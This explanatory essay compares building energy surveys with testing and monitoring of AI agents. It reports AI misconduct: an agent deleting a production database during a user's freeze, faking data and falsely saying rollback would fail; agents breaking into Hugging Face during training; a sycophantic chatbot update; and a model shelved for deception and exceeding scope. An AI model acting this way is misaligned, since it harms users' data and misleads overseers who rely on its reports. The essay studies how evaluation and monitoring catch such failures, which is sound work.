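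Williams and colleagues have some evidence that the simulator is accurate enough to predict rates. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in the simulator, most kinds of misbehavior were about as common as in its real work. This is a better check than the judge's opinion, but on these tasks the simulator can take many of the results from the record of the model's earlier run. The check also compares only rates, so it can't show that the simulator gave the right outcome for any particular action.

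Suppose an agent deletes a folder that it takes to be temporary. The tool simulator returns a success message, and the judge flags nothing. In the real system, another program stops working because it still needs the folder. The agent then receives an alert and has to decide whether to tell the user about its mistake. If the simulator never produces the alert, the developer will not learn what the agent would have done.

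## Investigations of failures after deployment

An engineer can enter only known causes into a model of a building, and a tool simulator produces only the faults that somebody thought of or recorded. Investigators who examine the real setting after a failure can find causes that the model or simulator left out. But a collection of such cases covers only the failures that somebody noticed, and it gives no failure rate because nobody has counted the uses that went well.

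### How the PROBE team examined buildings

Between 1995 and 2002, Britain's *Building Services Journal* published twenty surveys of recent buildings under the name PROBE, short for Post-occupancy Review of Buildings and their Engineering. Bordass and Leaman (2004), in *Probe*, describe how they and other consultants did the work. The journal had featured the buildings when they were new, and the team usually came back two to five years later. A typical study went as follows:

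1. The building's manager answered questions about how it operated and how much energy it used.
2. The investigators visited and divided the energy use among heating, lighting, fans, computers and other equipment.
3. The occupants filled in a standard questionnaire, and the team compared their answers with those from other buildings.
4. From the second round of studies onward, specialists also ran pressure tests to measure how much air leaked through the building's shell.
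5. The journal published the results under the building's real name.

The second step gives information that an ordinary bill lacks. Bordass, Cohen and colleagues report in *Assessing building performance in use 3* that the computer room in one small office, together with its air conditioning, drew an average of 6.5 kilowatts. The room ran day and night, so it used about 57,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or 59 for every square meter of the whole office. Designers often left such rooms out of their estimates.

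### Equipment that stayed on

Bordass and colleagues compared the first 16 buildings. All but one were described as energy efficient, yet their carbon emissions per square meter differed by a factor of six. Most used between 100 and 150 kilowatt-hours of gas per square meter a year, mainly for heating, while design estimates for such buildings were often around 50 or less.

The most common problem in the buildings that used the most electricity was that equipment ran for longer, and at higher power, than anyone had assumed. The reasons varied:

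- **Air leaks.** At HFS Gardner House, a company headquarters, so much outside air leaked in that the ventilation had to run for extra hours to keep people comfortable.
- **Shared equipment.** At the head office of the Cheltenham & Gloucester building society, the ventilation for a quarter of the offices used to run all night because it also served two server rooms.
- **Poor zoning.** At Rotherham Magistrates' Courts, the ventilation often ran at a generous rate when most of the courtrooms were empty.
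- **Confused sensors.** At HFS, light bounced off the window blinds onto the sensors that dimmed the lamps. Raising the sensors' settings to compensate reduced the savings from daylight.

The air leaks at HFS show how a model with the right physics can still mispredict energy use if it leaves out how a manager responds to the leaks. A modeler who knew the leakage rate would have increased the heating demand but probably kept the planned fan schedule. If leaks lead a manager to run the fans for 24 hours a day instead of 12, the fans use twice the predicted energy.

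A meter on the fans would have recorded the long hours but not the reason for them. An engineer who saw only the readings might have blamed the timer and reset it, leaving the staff uncomfortable and the leaks unrepaired. Leaks were common, and the *PROBE TECHNICAL REVIEW* reports that only two of the eight buildings in the second round met reasonable standards of airtightness.

Many of the buildings lacked even the readings. Monthly gas bills often contained estimates instead of measurements. Computer rooms hardly ever had their own meters. Most kitchens didn't either, and usually nobody read the meters in those that did.

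### Buildings that needed too much attention

Bordass, Leaman and Ruyssevelt (2000), in *Assessing building performance in use 5*, trace many of these problems to buildings that need more attention than their occupiers can give. In one office, having the supplier diagnose a fault in the lighting controls would have cost as much as a year's electricity for the lights. At a medical center, the roof windows could only be reached by ladder, and nobody got around to adding remote controls. Some rooms overheated, and the tenants installed cooling units in a few of them.

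The Elizabeth Fry Building at the University of East Anglia, by contrast, used much more gas at first than it did later. After independent monitoring revealed faults in its controls, the university upgraded them and learned how to run the building. It then had the lowest gas consumption of the 16. A design forecast could therefore have looked badly wrong or nearly right, depending on the year someone checked it.

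The journal had picked the buildings when they were new, before anyone knew how they would perform, so the PROBE team could compare successes with failures. Of the air-conditioned offices, Cheltenham & Gloucester's head office had the most conventional design and the fewest claims made for its efficiency, but it used the least energy for heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting. Its managers also gave more attention to energy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a simple design from that of good management.

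The sample was still far from random, because the journal wanted interesting buildings and the occupiers had to cooperate. The team withdrew if a manager had not supplied the basic information after a month and two reminders. Few buildings dropped out, but the managers of those that did were probably the ones with the least time, so the surveys may understate how often buildings suffer from poor management.

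Innovate UK (2016), a government agency, later found the same kinds of trouble in a larger study of 50 British buildings. Projects had big problems configuring their electronic control systems, and some could not get the controls or meters on their solar panels and biomass boilers to work properly. Cohen, Ruyssevelt and colleagues, in *Building intelligence in use*, had already warned that intelligent controls are only as good as the people who install, adjust, hand over and manage them.

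Bordass and Leaman say the building industry learns slowly because designers and builders move on to the next project as soon as they finish a building. They may hear about a disaster but rarely hear about a mediocre result, so they repeat the design that caused it. AI developers are better placed to learn, because many keep running their product after release and can see how people use it.

### GPT-4o and a fault that users liked

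In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing before release in unusual detail.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities, behavior and safety generally produced good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

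The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The problem with the A/B test was what OpenAI measured. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied partly on those ratings. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the extra flattery then raises the results of a test based on the same ratings. More realistic simulated users would not have fixed this, because the A/B test already used real users.

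OpenAI also suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report testing it directly by retraining the model without the new signal. It also does not report how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update, so the case shows that the tests could miss this fault but not how large the fault was.

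Deployment simulation might have done better at detecting the flattery, since flattery can appear in a single reply. A fixed set of graders would have missed it unless one of them checked for sycophancy. The open-ended search for new kinds of misbehavior had a better chance of finding it, because users noticed the change within days.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

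Lemkin made the failure public on social media. According to NDTV (2025), he also accused the agent of covering up earlier bugs with fake data and false reports about its tests. Anyone relying on the agent's reports would have learned about those problems late or not at all.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the finished software used. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

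These measures limit the damage, but they don't explain why the agent ignored the freeze. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence, since the agent had also been wrong about whether the data was recoverable. If the empty results mattered, a useful simulation would need to combine them with a freeze the user had set earlier and a database the agent could delete.

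Masad promised a postmortem, but the public statements cover the deletion and the repairs, not the tests that Replit ran before release. The case therefore doesn't show whether the agent wrongly passed a simulated test or was never tested in this situation. It is much stronger evidence about the missing barrier between the two databases.

### An attack that began during development

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, activity leading up to the breach began in May, and the main attack started on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13.

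OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents in training, especially of their written reasoning, but also of the tools they use and the actions they take. The incident therefore seems to have occurred during development, not in the use of a released product, and it reveals a different weakness in pre-deployment testing. If an agent can reach outside systems, a test can cause the harm it was meant to predict, yet developers usually assume that whatever an agent does before release stays inside the test.

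The timing of a developer's response to a warning also matters. OpenAI did not prevent the attack in July, whatever it knew about the activity in May. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Its first guidelines include a section on investigating incidents. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

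### A release that testing stopped

A list of incidents leaves out the failures that testing prevented. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back with the user.

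*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorized and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. Replit's agent had failed in both ways a year earlier, when it acted during a freeze and then misinformed its user about the damage. This makes the two evaluations look well chosen, but it doesn't show that they would have caught the fault in Replit's agent.

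OpenAI had also changed its release rules. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. After the rollback, it promised to treat deception and other behavioral problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was imperfect. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. Even a good simulation can't prevent a failure if the developer releases the model anyway, as OpenAI did in 2025 despite its testers' doubts.

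Still, nobody can confirm that the tests were right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model never reached the public:

| Decision | Model would behave badly in use | Model would behave well in use |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Visible if somebody notices | Visible, but rarely investigated |
| Withhold | Never observed | Never observed |

The comparison with its predecessor is a good reason for caution, even without a reliable failure rate. But the public can't work out how often testing succeeds by comparing the number of shelved models with the number of incidents, because developers may withhold or retrain other models without announcing it. OpenAI confirmed this decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

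### Rates from monitoring

Unlike case studies, systematic monitoring can count all uses, including those without a failure. OpenAI's check of its GPT-5.4 forecasts did this for a sample of ChatGPT conversations from a two-week period. The sample covered less than 0.1 percent of conversations in that period, assuming ChatGPT still had at least the 500 million weekly users of a year earlier and each started at least one conversation a week.

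Such a small share is not necessarily a problem if the sample is large and random. The omission of Codex and other companies' products matters more, because agents do much of their work there. Comparable figures for deployed agents are hard to find.

A monitoring report has to state two things besides the number of failures. Let *K* be the number of real failures that the monitor finds, *c* the share of activity it reads and *s* the share of failures it catches in what it reads. The estimated total is

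*K* / (*c* × *s*)

Suppose Riley handles a million calls in a year. A monitor reads 60 percent of them, catches 70 percent of the skipped card freezes in those calls, and finds 420. Dividing 420 by a million gives 0.42 failures per 1,000 calls, which is below a contractual limit of one per 1,000. But the monitor catches only 42 percent of all failures (0.6 × 0.7), so the corrected total is 420/0.42, or 1,000 failures, which is exactly at the limit.

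This correction assumes that failures are equally common in the calls that the monitor doesn't read. They may not be, for example if the bank keeps its wealthiest customers' calls private and those customers make more complicated requests. Monitoring coverage may also differ between a developer's own agents and its customers'. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separately describes close monitoring of models that the company's employees use and safeguards against misuse and misalignment for models it has released. A low failure rate among employees would be weak evidence about customers with different tools and aims.

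### Whether the causes match

Four causes that are common in accounts of the energy performance gap also appear in the AI cases, but they don't all match equally well:

| Cause | Buildings | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Longer hours and more computers than designers assumed | More people asking ChatGPT for personal advice |
| Faulty handover | Occupiers received controls that still needed adjusting | Replit's user received an agent that could reach live data |
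| Unmodeled users | People closed the blinds and left the lights on | People gave flattering replies good ratings |
| Misleading measures | Few complaints while equipment ran needlessly | Good ratings for a sycophantic model |

The last row is the closest match. Bordass and colleagues found that wasteful settings often stayed in place because they caused the least trouble for occupants and managers. A manager who judged the building by complaints would have thought it was running well. OpenAI similarly took users' approval as a sign that the GPT-4o update was good for them. In both cases, the people giving the feedback could not easily notice the harm, or had no reason to object to it.

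The comparison with design estimates also holds fairly well for changes in use. OpenAI says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown over the previous year and had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A test based on older habits would have given such conversations too little weight, just as a design estimate that assumes short working hours gives too little weight to evening use.

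The comparison with buildings is weaker on handover. A builder leaves once the building is finished, and the faults that PROBE found had often lasted for years. Replit was still running its platform when the database disappeared, so it could change the protections for its users within days, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone in about 24 hours. This central control also spreads faults quickly. A bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people over a weekend, whereas a badly set timer affects one building.

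Some of the AI failures have no real counterpart in the PROBE surveys of buildings. The surveys found nothing comparable to an agent attacking another party. A faulty boiler may give a false reading, but Replit's agent went further and wrongly reported that the damage could not be repaired. Investigators therefore need independent records of what an agent did, because its own account may be part of the failure.

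Three incidents are too few to show that failures in the two fields happen for the same reasons, and the four causes are broad enough to fit many kinds of failure. A fairer test would copy the way PROBE chose its buildings. Investigators would pick a set of agents at release, return to all of them a year or two later whether or not anyone had complained, and examine each agent's tool records and permissions and its users' habits. They could then check whether the four causes were also present in the agents that worked well.
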